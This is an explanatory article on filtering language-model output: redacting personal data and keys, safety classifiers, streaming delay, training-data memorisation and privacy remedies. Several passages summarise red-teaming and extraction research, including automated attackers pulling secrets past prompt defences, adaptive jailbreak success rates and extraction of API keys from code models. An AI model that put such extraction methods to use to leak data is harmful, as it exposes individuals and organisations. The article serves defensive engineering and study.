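# Filtering a language model's output after generation: redacting personal data, classifying for safety, and the delay this adds

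## What an output filter is and where it sits in a language model system

A large language model is a program that continues text a small piece at a time, for example by answering a question. Companies use these models in customer-service chats, coding tools and office help desks, where the models sometimes produce text the company would not want to deliver, such as a stranger's phone number, a working password or instructions for hurting someone. An output filter is a check on the generated text that runs outside the model, either before the text reaches a person or another program or shortly afterwards. It can be a few lines of code that search for a known password, or a second language model. Vendors mostly sell these checks as "guardrails" or "content filters", usually bundled with a similar check on what the user typed.

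### One request, from prompt to log

Suppose a company uses a language model for its IT help desk and lets the model search its support documents. An employee writes that the sales dashboard won't load. The prompt consists of that message, the company's standing instructions, and any documents the search turned up.

Many systems check the prompt first. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the documentation for a filtering service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a typical order. The service checks the prompt against every policy the customer has switched on, in parallel to save time. If the prompt violates a policy, the user gets a prewritten message and the service discards the call to the model.

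The help-desk question is harmless, so it goes through and the model starts generating tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It computes each token from everything that came before. Sending the reader text while the model is still producing the rest is called streaming. OpenAI's guide for developers shows a streamed joke in which "Why", "don't", "scientists", "trust" and "atoms" each arrive in a separate message. By default, OpenAI sends nothing until the reply is complete. A phone number or a key usually takes several tokens, so for a fraction of a second only part of it has been generated.

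Say the finished reply is this:

> Your dashboard key has expired. Paste in this one: demo-7Q4X-91LM. If that fails, call the database administrator at home on 555-0142.

The phone number is personal data, or PII (personally identifiable information), which Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* defines as any information that can identify a particular individual. The string after "this one" is an API key, a secret that one program presents to another to gain access. It doesn't identify anyone, but anybody who has it can get at the sales data. The model may have copied both from a support document or reproduced them from memorised training text.

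Now the output filter runs. The action the company has chosen for a reply like this one determines what appears on the employee's screen.

| Action | What the employee receives |
|---|---|
| Block | Sorry, I can't show that answer. |
| Redact | Your dashboard key has expired. Paste in this one: {API_KEY}. If that fails, call the database administrator at home on {PHONE}. |
| Regenerate | Your dashboard key has expired. Request a new one through the IT portal, and contact the database team if that fails. |
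| Annotate only | The original reply, key and phone number included. The company's software also gets a note that the filter found one secret and one phone number. |

Blocking removes the one useful fact in the reply, that the key has expired. Redaction, which replaces the offending text and keeps the rest, preserves that fact but leaves an instruction nobody can follow. Regeneration gives the best result here but requires a second run of the model. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, the manual for a library of such checks, describes how the software sends the model an error message explaining what was wrong and asks again. The second attempt may also have problems, so it needs a check too. Annotation alone protects nobody and is mainly useful in trials. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends it for finding out what a filter would have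 blocked before the filter affects any customers.

Some companies also pass blocked requests to another model. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5.2 model, and its apps send many blocked requests to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Other blocked requests get no answer, and a block can also come partway through a reply, after the user has seen some of it.

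When Microsoft's filter stops a reply, the calling program receives "content_filter" as the reason the text ended. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft delivers the reply unfiltered, and the request still counts as a success. The only sign of trouble is an error message inside the filter results, which the calling program has to look for. Anyone auditing such a system should find out early whether the program checks for that message.

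The last step is logging. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content appears as plain text in the service's logs if the customer has switched them on. Anyone with access to those logs can then read the key, even though the employee never sees it.

The path gets longer when the model acts as an agent, which means it can operate other software. It might then put the phone number into an email or a database entry without showing it to the employee. Microsoft offers checks at four points for agents: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The checks on tool calls and tool responses are still in preview. Amazon's personal-data filter skips the text a model passes to a tool, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*.

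### Two jobs: redaction and safety classification

Products tend to sell output filtering as one thing. It covers two jobs that have little in common technically.

Redaction requires locating the unwanted items in the text. The detector must return spans, each with a beginning, an end and a type, so that the software can replace exactly the right characters. For the help-desk reply, it should return two spans, a secret and a phone number. OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model for this job, in April 2026. It labels a whole text in a single pass and marks eight kinds of span, which AWS's *OpenAI privacy-filter for PII detection and masking is now available* (2026) lists as account numbers, addresses, emails, names, phone numbers, URLs, dates and secrets.

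A safety classifier gives a score or grade for how harmful a reply is, taken as a whole or together with the question that led to it. Microsoft's classifiers, for instance, grade text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) studies a system in which a refusal replaces any reply that the classifier labels unsafe.

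Neither detector can replace the other. A classifier that checks for violence or hate would pass the help-desk reply, which is polite and helpful but contains a live key. A redactor would pass instructions for making a poison if they contained no personal data. Giving the redactor a longer list of things to cut would not help, because the harm in such instructions is spread over the whole text. AWS offers masking only with its sensitive-information filters, and it can block or report harmful content. A toy example in the Guardrails AI manual shows what can happen when a filter cuts words from harmful text instead. Its toxic-language check deletes the listed word from the reply "damn you!", and the user receives "you!".

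A system that needs to both catch harmful replies and redact personal data runs a detector for each. For example, the filtering layer around the Polish language models in *PLLuM* (2025) blocks, corrects or redirects harmful replies, and uses separate modules to find and redact personal data.

Precision and recall measure how well either kind of detector works. Precision is the share of flagged items that should have been flagged, and recall is the share of items needing a flag that the detector flagged. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability of harm, on 970 prompts, 720 of them labelled harmful. With the cut-off at 0.5, Jev blocked 698 of the harmful prompts and 24 of the 250 harmless ones, so recall (698 of 720) and precision (698 of 722) were both about 97%. Jev also checked replies, but only where the prompt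 had scored in an uncertain middle range. It blocked 13 replies in these much harder cases, and a co-author who read them found 7 harmful and 6 safe, a precision of 54%.

A redactor is scored on spans of text and a safety classifier on whole replies, so the same percentage can mean quite different things. If a redactor has 95% recall and its misses are independent, the chance that it lets through at least one number from a reply containing five phone numbers is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Its false alarms do little harm, because mistaking an order number for a phone number spoils only one phrase.

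When a safety classifier raises a false alarm, the reader loses the whole answer or gets a worse one. In June 2026, the question "What is protein?" made Anthropic's system switch from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. About a day later, the same question got a normal response. Missing context causes much of the trouble. Cognetti and Krishnamachari gave Jev each reply without the question it answered, and it blocked an answer about choking an opponent in judo. It let through the answer to "Where can I find people to shoot?" with a harm score of only 0.01. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the answer said, but the study's main counts use the prompt's label.

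### Output filtering and the other layers

Before the output filter runs, a company can try to keep the phone number and the key off the screen by cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering the prompt.

Cleaning the training data means removing personal data and secrets before the model learns from them. It uses some of the same tools as output filtering, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) mentions training text as one use for OpenAI's new model. But cleaning only affects what the model learned. It doesn't help if the dashboard key is in a support document that someone wrote last week, because the model gets the key from the prompt.

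Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers show it examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for declining them. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classes these methods separately from automated detection on inputs and outputs, and treats the methods' reliability as an open question. Training makes a refusal likely but not certain, so a determined user can keep trying. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a model three secrets and used an automated attacker to try to extract them. Written rules and input filtering all failed within 300 rounds, while set-ups that compared each reply with the protected text leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because the researchers counted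 leaks by much the same text comparison, so a disguised secret could have escaped both the filter and the count. Most of them also work for Swept AI, which promotes its own tools for verifying such defences. Still, a text comparison has an advantage over a trained refusal, because a user's arguments have no effect on how it checks a reply.

Prompt filtering is the most similar method to output filtering. *NeuroFilter* (2026) argues for it because it can stop an attack before the system uses any computing on a reply. Amazon charges only for the check when the filter blocks a prompt, but charges for both the check and the generated text when it blocks a reply. However, a prompt may not show what the model will write. For example, a question about a broken dashboard gives no sign that the reply will contain a home phone number. The extraction experiments in *CTIGuardian* (2025) found that prompts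 that looked harmless could leak sensitive information, so the framework adds a redactor for the output.

A safety classifier that checks only the prompt can also miss harmful requests. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, first built a defence that protected the model only when a classifier flagged the prompt as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful test requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the attacks that succeeded. They then dropped the classifier, hardened every prompt and added a check on every reply. Attacks succeeded less often than under any other defence they tried, and most of the advantage over prompt hardening alone came from the output check. But refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, and an attacker with ten tries still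 succeeded on up to 45% of the harmful requests.

A check on the reply can catch things that earlier layers miss because it works on the text the reader would actually get, but adding one isn't always worthwhile. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment, selective review of replies cut the number of harmful prompts that got an answer from 47 to 40 out of 720, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 4 to 10 out of 250. Their target was a very small model writing at most 120 tokens, so these figures may not carry over to larger systems.

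An output check also runs later than the other safeguards. Developers clean data and train models long before the employee types anything. A check on the prompt can run alongside the model, as OpenAI's *How to use guardrails* describes, and a fast one may finish before the first words are ready. An output check can't start until the model has produced some text, and by then the employee is already waiting for the answer.

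Developers can make the user wait for output checks or risk showing forbidden text. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes both options for the company's own library. By default, the library holds the reply until every check has finished. In the faster mode, it streams the text immediately and runs the output checks in parallel. OpenAI warns that forbidden text may then appear briefly before a check stops it. That may be tolerable for a rude remark, but a user can copy an API key in the second or two before it disappears. Half a reply is also harder to judge than a whole one, and when a developer requests moderation scores with a streamed reply, OpenAI sends them only once the full text exists.

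## Why language models repeat personal data and secrets from their training

If the home phone number in the help-desk reply didn't come from a support document, the model may have memorised it during training, months or years earlier. This ability is an unintended result of the way developers train models.

### How training can store a phone number

During training, a language model predicts each next token of a huge amount of existing text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The program tries to make this sum, called the loss, as small as possible:

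loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is a token of the training text, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it.

For most text, the model can lower its training loss by learning general patterns such as grammar. But no general rule predicts that a phone number starting with 555-01 ends in 42, so the model can only get those last digits right by storing them in some form.

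Suppose each digit of the phone number 555-0142 is one token. A model that has learned only that some digit comes next gives each possible digit a probability of 0.1, so its chance of writing the whole number is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. If training raises the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9⁷, about 48%. At 0.99 per digit, it is 93%. The loss on the number falls from 16.1 to 0.7 and then to 0.07. The loss is calculated the same way for a phone number as for a line of a nursery rhyme, so training favors reducing it in both cases.

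A model may need to memorise some of its training data to do well on new data, according to theoretical work cited in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025).

### What counts as memorisation

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memorisation by what the prompt contains when the model produces a piece of personal data.

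| Kind | What the prompt contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The text that came just before the item in the training data | "For urgent database problems, call the administrator at home on" |
| Associative | Something about the person, such as a name | "The phone number of Maria Jensen is" |
| Extractable | A general request that mentions nobody | "Please list some phone numbers" |

A different definition concerns how widely the item appeared in the training data. A string s is k-eidetic memorised if some prompt can get the model to write it and at most k training examples contain it:

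|{x ∈ X : s ⊂ x}| ≤ k

X is the set of training examples. If the administrator's number was in three of them and the model can reproduce it, the number is 3-eidetic memorised. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, explain that a low k is more worrying because a common word is in many documents, while a private person's name and phone number may be in only a few.

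The k-eidetic definition comes from a 2021 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. As *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts, they extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only ordinary queries. In 2023, Carlini and another group found that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a text is repeated in the training data and the amount of matching text in the prompt. The same year, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that ChatGPT could also be made to output training data, despite its additional training as an assistant.

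### Repetition, model size and the prompt

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) measured these effects on real contact details. They used seven open models whose training data included emails from Enron, the collapsed US energy company. Because that data is public, they could list 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that it definitely contained. They then collected 315,000 outputs from the models and counted how many of the listed items appeared at least once.

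| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

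Repetition in the training data has little effect on how often a model reproduces an email address until the address occurs more than 13 times. Beyond that the rate climbs steeply, and the model reproduced addresses that occurred at least 50 times about 160 times as often as those that occurred once. An address in an email signature is repeated this often because every message and quoted reply contains another copy.

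Deduplication, or removing repeated text before training, could reduce these leaks. If every address had leaked at the rate of those that occurred one to three times, the models would have revealed about 270 addresses instead of 1,843. This is a rough estimate, because Makhlouf and colleagues did not train a model on cleaned data. Removing identical documents would leave most of the problem in place, because fifty different emails with the same signature are not duplicates. Even after some deduplication, 4,422 addresses still appeared in the training data 50 times or more. A developer would have to look for repeated addresses and numbers within documents.

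Larger models also produced more real addresses. Four of the models, all from the Pythia family, differ only in size. When the prompt was a blank email header, the smallest, with 70 million parameters, produced about one real address per 5,000 prompts. The models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters produced 6, 88 and 263 per 5,000.

Longer prompts often extract more memorized text, but not always. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that success rose sharply as the matching text in the prompt grew from 25 to 50 tokens, and only a little after that. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, trained small models on medical text in four languages and counted the passages that the models reproduced, whether or not they contained personal data. When prompts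 grew from 5 words to 25, the count rose from over 8,000 to over 13,000 in Italian and from about 1,200 to 2,700 in French, but in English longer prompts eventually lowered it. Each language had its own base model, so language may not be the only cause of these differences.

A model can repeat a passage that appeared only once in its training data if the prompt contains enough matching text. Al Sahili and colleagues tested a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 1,000 such passages. Using the first 50 tokens of each passage as a prompt, they recovered the next 50 exactly about half the time. The passages came from a benchmark designed for extraction tests, so the recovery rate for ordinary text would probably be much lower.

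### Memory or guesswork

A model can produce a correct phone number or email address without having memorised it. If the prompt contains the name Maria Jensen and then the word "email", a model can write maria.jensen@gmail.com even if that address wasn't in its training data, and the address may well be correct. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies counted many such guesses as leaks.

To separate the two, they measure how much of the answer the prompt already gives away:

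c(s, p) = LCS(ν(s), ν(p)) / |ν(s)|

Here, s is the target and p is the prompt. The function ν removes punctuation and capital letters (for phone numbers, everything except digits), and LCS is the length of the longest run of characters that both strings contain. If the target is 555-0142 and the prompt mentions a fax number, 555-0143, the two share the run 555014, which is six of the seven digits, so c is 0.86. For email addresses, the researchers score the parts before and after the @ sign separately and take the average, weighted by length.

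One study tested three open multilingual models in 32 languages. All three were trained on a public collection of web pages. Each prompt was the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number in the training data, and the study took the model's most likely continuation.

| Model size (parameters) | Email addresses reproduced | Phone numbers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 111 (0.23%) | 17 (0.03%) |
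| 1.3 billion | 364 (0.75%) | 91 (0.19%) |
| 13 billion | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |

Even these low rates depended mostly on clues in the prompts. In the largest model, c averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the rest. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers kept only the prompts with c below 0.5, the success rate dropped to almost zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by one or two digits. There were a few exceptions, such as an email address in Belarusian that the appendix lists as reproduced by the largest model with an overlap of 0.00, and an English phone number with 0.20.

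The most convincing evidence comes from addresses that were never in the training data, which the models could only guess from clues. When the clues were equally strong, the models got these addresses right about as often as the ones in the training data.

Prompts that gave only a person's details, such as a name, produced even less. The largest model got 172 email addresses right across six wordings of the prompt, a rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses that mostly followed the person's name. The model also got 12 phone numbers right, but in each case the digits were already part of the person's email address.

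The researchers also prompted the models for lists of email addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone. In about 328 million tokens of output, the largest model produced 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers that were in its training data, under 0.3% of all the addresses and numbers it generated. The researchers call this negligible, partly because many of the items were generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@". Some of the phone numbers may also be invented ones that match by chance, because a large web collection contains so many numbers. But even a fraction of 2,074 phone numbers would be a lot if they belonged to private people.

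These models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Because their training data is public, they are useful for showing that a test of any model has to control for clues, but they can't show how much a current commercial model has memorised. The researchers found that success rates rise with model size, and they didn't study fine-tuning. In the tests with clues, they also took only the most likely continuation, while a chatbot that samples its words may give a different answer each time.

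Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, 5,000 prompts, each a blank email header with nothing after "From", "To" and "Subject". On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails.

They checked every address against the training data. The same replies contained 4,963 different strings formatted like email addresses, and the check verified only 7.5% of them. With another model and more specific prompts, they got 1,632 address-like strings and 27 real ones. Counting by format would have overstated that leak about sixtyfold. A model continuing "please send an email to" will nearly always write something with an @ sign, whether or not the address exists. The check, however, undercounts leaks because it misses real addresses from outside the Enron emails.

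The two studies disagree less than it seems, because they count different things. Luo and colleagues count how often a prompt produces one particular address, while Makhlouf and colleagues count any real address in thousands of replies. The 374 they found are only 0.43% of the 86,689 available. Luo and colleagues also tested the same model, GPT-J-6B, on the Enron emails themselves, using the text before each address as the prompt, and it reproduced 333 addresses, or 0.95%.

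Researchers disagree mainly about the cause. In that Enron test, c averaged 0.77 for the addresses the model got right and 0.55 for the others, which again suggests guessing from clues. But a blank header contains almost nothing of any address, so clues in the prompt can't explain the 374. The model may have created its own clues by writing a common name and "enron.com", since the pattern first.last@enron.com will then sometimes match a real employee's address, as Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge. But guessing doesn't easily explain the effect of repetition, because an address is no easier to guess when it appeared in fifty emails instead of one, unless common names also happen to be the most repeated.

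Models probably memorise contact details that occur many times in their training data, and much of the remaining apparent leakage is probably guesswork. One team sorted its results by clues and the other by repetition, so nobody can yet say how large each share is. However, "negligible" is too strong a word for data like the Enron emails.

Whether a model copied personal data or guessed it makes no difference to the person exposed, but it matters to a developer choosing a remedy. Deleting an address from the training data prevents the model from copying it but not from guessing it.

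### Private records used in fine-tuning

Companies often train an existing model further on their own documents, which is called fine-tuning. Those documents can be far more sensitive than web pages. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans, using 26,306 discharge letters from a German hospital. They masked personal data in the plans the models were trained to produce, so names appeared only in the input and the models didn't need to learn them for the task.

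The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with four remedies. The best known is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise to each training step. It comes with a mathematical guarantee. For any two sets of training data D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

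where M is the training procedure. A small ε means that the result would have been almost equally likely without the record. The main comparison used ε = 6, which allows the probability to change by a factor of up to e⁶, or about 400. Protection in practice is usually much better than this worst case, but the guarantee itself is weak at that setting.

Regularisation also takes place during fine-tuning, alternating normal training with steps that discourage the model from memorising names. On the discharge letters, it led the model to reproduce far more names than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the researchers left it out of their repeated runs.

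The other two remedies come after fine-tuning. Unlearning trains the model to give lower probabilities to chosen names. Preference training uses pairs of texts, one with names and one with the names masked, and rewards the model for favouring the masked version.

For the test, the researchers gave a one-billion-parameter model the real text before a name, plus the name's first letter. The figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over three to five runs.

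| Training | Names completed correctly | Different names among them | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (one run) | 25 | 15 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 14.0 | 0.719 |
| Differential privacy | 27.3 | 13.0 | 0.701 |
| Unlearning | 29.0 | 13.8 | 0.700 |
| Preference training | 31.0 | 13.0 | 0.721 |

Szep and colleagues conclude that the best remedies removed only about 40% of direct memorisation. The evidence for that figure is weak. One of the five ordinary runs completed 91 names and the other four between 29 and 36, so a single run accounts for much of the apparent improvement. The number of distinct names is nearly the same for every method in the table. The model that had never seen the letters still completed 25 names, presumably because a first letter and some context are often enough to guess a common one. Such guesses make up much of the test's count, and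 no remedy applied to the hospital's data can remove them.

A broader test counted any name from the hospital's data that appeared in the output, whether or not it was the right one. The average count was 1,562 after ordinary fine-tuning and 327 with differential privacy. Unlearning made no difference to the count, and preference training made little. But the original model's count was 1,940 before any fine-tuning, so common names inflate this measure too. The models trained with differential privacy also sometimes repeated themselves, which would lower the count without making anyone's data safer.

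Results changed with model size. In a model with eight billion parameters, preference training cut the number of names completed correctly from 48 to 3, but it also lowered the task score from 0.739 to 0.701. Differential privacy and unlearning didn't reduce the number of names, which was 50 with differential privacy and 51 with unlearning. These are single runs, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. The unlearning test was also hard, because the researchers trained the model to forget one set of names and then tested it on others. It doesn't show how well unlearning removes the names it targets.

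Differential privacy protects individual records, so better tuning won't fully protect a patient who appears in many of them. If twenty letters mention the same person, the model can still learn the name from all twenty together, even when the influence of each letter is limited.

Repetition mattered less here than in the Enron study. The number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model reproduced it. Some of the most frequent names were in letter headers, which were useless for the task, and the model memorised these names only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. Fine-tuning also went through the same letters repeatedly, so the model saw even rare names many times.

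A company can test its fine-tuned model for leaks before releasing it, but a clean result doesn't guarantee that the model won't leak data. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes experiments with made-up secrets planted in fine-tuning data, and warns that when some queries fail to recover a secret, others might still succeed. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports "assisted memorization", in which personal data that a model could not reproduce right after training on it becomes extractable as training continues. The company therefore needs to test the model again after every update.

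### Passwords and keys in code models

API keys give clearer evidence of memorisation than email addresses do, because a model can't work out a key from someone's name. A random string of 32 characters drawn from 16 symbols has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that writes a real key almost certainly copied it.

Such keys get into training data because programmers leave them in code they publish on sites such as GitHub. Most of what code models memorise is harmless. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that software licences were by far the most commonly memorised text, and that models memorise frequent, simple snippets most. But a key pasted into many files is also frequent, so a model may memorise it too.

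In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on code containing real keys, 100 from each of five providers, then tried to extract them. At best, they recovered an average of 35 keys per provider from two of the models and 49 from the third. Results varied widely by provider, and one model yielded 62 Google keys but only 6 OpenAI keys. Fine-tuning on a small set of keys makes memorisation much more likely than ordinary training does, so these rates don't carry over to commercial products.

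The researchers also tested three models they had not trained. Qwen3-27B produced two DeepSeek keys and one Google key, GPT-Codex 5.3 produced one DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced two. The researchers found all six keys in public code on GitHub. For ethical reasons they didn't test whether any still worked, so some may be expired, or dummies from a tutorial. They present the keys as representative examples, which can't be used to estimate how often this happens but do show that training a model as an assistant doesn't reliably stop it from repeating a key.

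In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider range of data, including names, addresses, passwords and keys, in the output of five commercial models given programming tasks. They confirmed an average of 92.6 leaks per model. Because the companies don't publish their training data, the researchers searched GitHub for matches. They counted an item only if it had between 1 and 100 matches and two of the researchers judged from the surrounding code that it was real. They regard the count as a minimum, because programmers may have deleted some of the original code since the models were trained. But it could also be too high, because a model can produce a real person's name by chance.

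The most direct way to stop a model from repeating secrets is to find them in the data before training. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) recommends scanning the training data with tools that detect leaked credentials, and suggests differential privacy as a further option. A company that has leaked a key can also cancel it, which makes every memorised copy useless, but a leaked home address can't be cancelled.

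### What is left for an output filter

Cleaning the training data and training the model differently both reduce leaks, but several kinds still get through. A general-purpose model is most likely to leak contact details that appear in many places on the web. Some of these do little harm, such as a company's switchboard number, but the Enron addresses belonged to individual employees. Fine-tuned models can also leak names and details from private records, and none of the remedies tested on the hospital letters removed them reliably. Code models occasionally repeat a working key, and one key is enough to let an intruder in. Models can also guess personal data correctly, which cleaning the training data cannot prevent.

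The filter receives only the finished text, with no record of how the model produced it, so it flags invented phone numbers along with real ones. This is usually acceptable, because an invented number is of no use to the reader and may belong to a real person.

It is unknown how often a filter would catch such a leak in everyday use, because all these researchers were trying to get personal data out of a model, unlike an employee asking about a broken dashboard.

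## Deciding which text to check, what to remove and what to put in its place

A home address in a model's reply may come from memorised training text, the user's prompt, a document found by a search or a database queried by a tool, or the model may have made it up. Even a perfect detector only finds addresses, so before choosing a detector, a developer has to decide which addresses the reader should see, where else in the system to look for them, and what to do with the ones that should be removed.

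### One address in five situations

Suppose Maria Jensen lives at 14 Mill Lane, and a model writes that address in five different replies.

| Source of the address | What happened | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Maria asks for a letter to her landlord and types her address for the top of the page. | Keep |
| A retrieved document | A colleague asks about parking permits, and the search turns up a staff list with home addresses. | Remove |
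| A tool result | Maria, logged in to a shop, asks where her parcel is going, and the model looks up the order. | Keep |
| Training data | A stranger asks where Maria Jensen lives, and the model reproduces the address from an old web page. | Remove |
| Invention | A user asks for a short story, and the model gives a character an address that happens to be Maria's. | Keep |

A detector that reads only the reply marks "14 Mill Lane" every time, whether or not it should be removed. Knowing where the address came from isn't enough to decide either. If a different customer asks about Maria's parcel, the shop's model should not reveal where it is going. If the address comes from a retrieved contact page and is the company's office, the reader needs it. Even an invented address can do harm when it answers the question "Where does Maria Jensen live?", because somebody may go there.

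The software that assembles the prompt can supply some of the missing information by telling the filter which words the user typed and which came from a document or a tool. One simple rule is to let through any address that appears in the user's own message. This leaves the address in the letter to the landlord, but if a stranger asks whether Maria Jensen lives at 14 Mill Lane, the filter will also pass a reply that confirms it. Masking the address wouldn't help much, because a reply of "yes" would still tell the stranger where she lives.

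Checking the user's permissions before a document search or tool lookup is safer, because the model can't copy a staff list it never received. An address in the output that matches nothing in the prompt must have come from training data or been made up.

The source of the personal data also determines who can fix the problem. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), by the French data protection regulator CNIL, notes that people may think a model contains their data when the data came from a web search or an attached document collection. If it came from a collection, whoever added the collection has to handle the complaint and can usually delete the entry. The CNIL's earlier draft, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), also made users responsible for personal data that a model infers from their own prompts. The current version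 leaves much of the division of responsibility to a later guide.

### Channels other than the visible reply

An agent produces a lot of text that the user never sees, including tool calls, messages to other agents, notes saved to memory and logs. Many models also write out their reasoning before the answer, and this reasoning trace can itself contain personal data.

Suppose the help desk masks the administrator's home number, but only in visible replies. The employee sees {PHONE}, but the agent has also sent the original text to a second agent, which opens a repair ticket and emails it, including the number, to an outside contractor. The first agent has also saved the conversation to memory, and a week later it uses those notes to answer somebody else. The filter checks that reply and can mask the number there, but it never checked the email.

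AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* recommends putting every output path through the same filter, because attackers sometimes try to get data out through paths other than the visible reply. Personal data can also remain in stored text. Amazon's memory service for agents removes it from long-term records by default, but short-term memory keeps the original text, so a company that is not allowed to store personal data in any form has to filter the text before saving it.

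The same detector can sensibly be used everywhere, but what happens to the data it finds should depend on where the text is going. If Maria's shop sends a courier's software {ADDRESS} instead of the real address, the parcel won't arrive. For tool calls, a developer needs a list of which tools may receive which data, so that the address goes to the courier but not into a web search.

AWS advises logging the type of data, the filter's action and the destination for every detection. An entry such as "phone number, masked, visible reply" is enough for an audit and doesn't store the number again. AWS also suggests setting an alarm for a sudden rise in detections, which can be the first sign that someone is trying to extract data.

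### Masking, replacing or blocking

Amazon's filter can block a reply that contains personal data or mask the data with numbered tags such as NAME-1 and EMAIL-1, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*. Microsoft's filter can annotate a reply, or annotate it and block the entire output if it finds any personal data of the chosen type. Developers using Microsoft's filter need a separate tool to mask the data and keep the rest of the answer.

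The choice between masking and blocking matters most for long, useful answers. Suppose a summary contains ten harmless items, and the detector has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one. Masking removes an average of 0.2 items per summary. Blocking removes the whole summary if the detector flags any item, which happens about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰) if the mistakes are independent.

Microsoft lets developers choose the mode for each type of data, which helps them avoid unnecessary blocking. The types include passport numbers and bank accounts, but also airports, cities and states. A travel assistant could block replies containing passport numbers and rarely inconvenience anyone, but it would be useless if it blocked every reply containing a city.

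When a developer chooses masking, the replacement text affects how much of the answer readers can still understand. For example, a summary of a support call might read, "Maria Jensen reported the fault to Peter Holm. Holm asked Jensen to call him on 555-0142."

| Replacement | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Typed placeholder | {NAME} reported the fault to {NAME}. {NAME} asked {NAME} to call him on {PHONE}. |
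| Numbered placeholder | {NAME-1} reported the fault to {NAME-2}. {NAME-2} asked {NAME-1} to call him on {PHONE-1}. |
| Consistent pseudonym | Anna Berg reported the fault to Tom Lund. Lund asked Berg to call him on 555-0199. |

With plain placeholders, the reader can't tell who should call whom. Numbering the placeholders solves this if the software recognises that "Jensen" and "Maria Jensen" are the same person. Pseudonyms read most naturally, and another program can process the text as it would the original. But a reader may not realise that the names are false, and someone may dial a false phone number and reach a stranger. Pseudonyms therefore suit names in test data or research better than contact details in a customer's chat.

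To keep pseudonyms consistent throughout a conversation, the software needs a table that links each one to the real name. The software can also use the table to restore the real names for readers entitled to see them. An intruder who obtains the table can link every pseudonym to a real name, so the table needs at least as much security as the original text.

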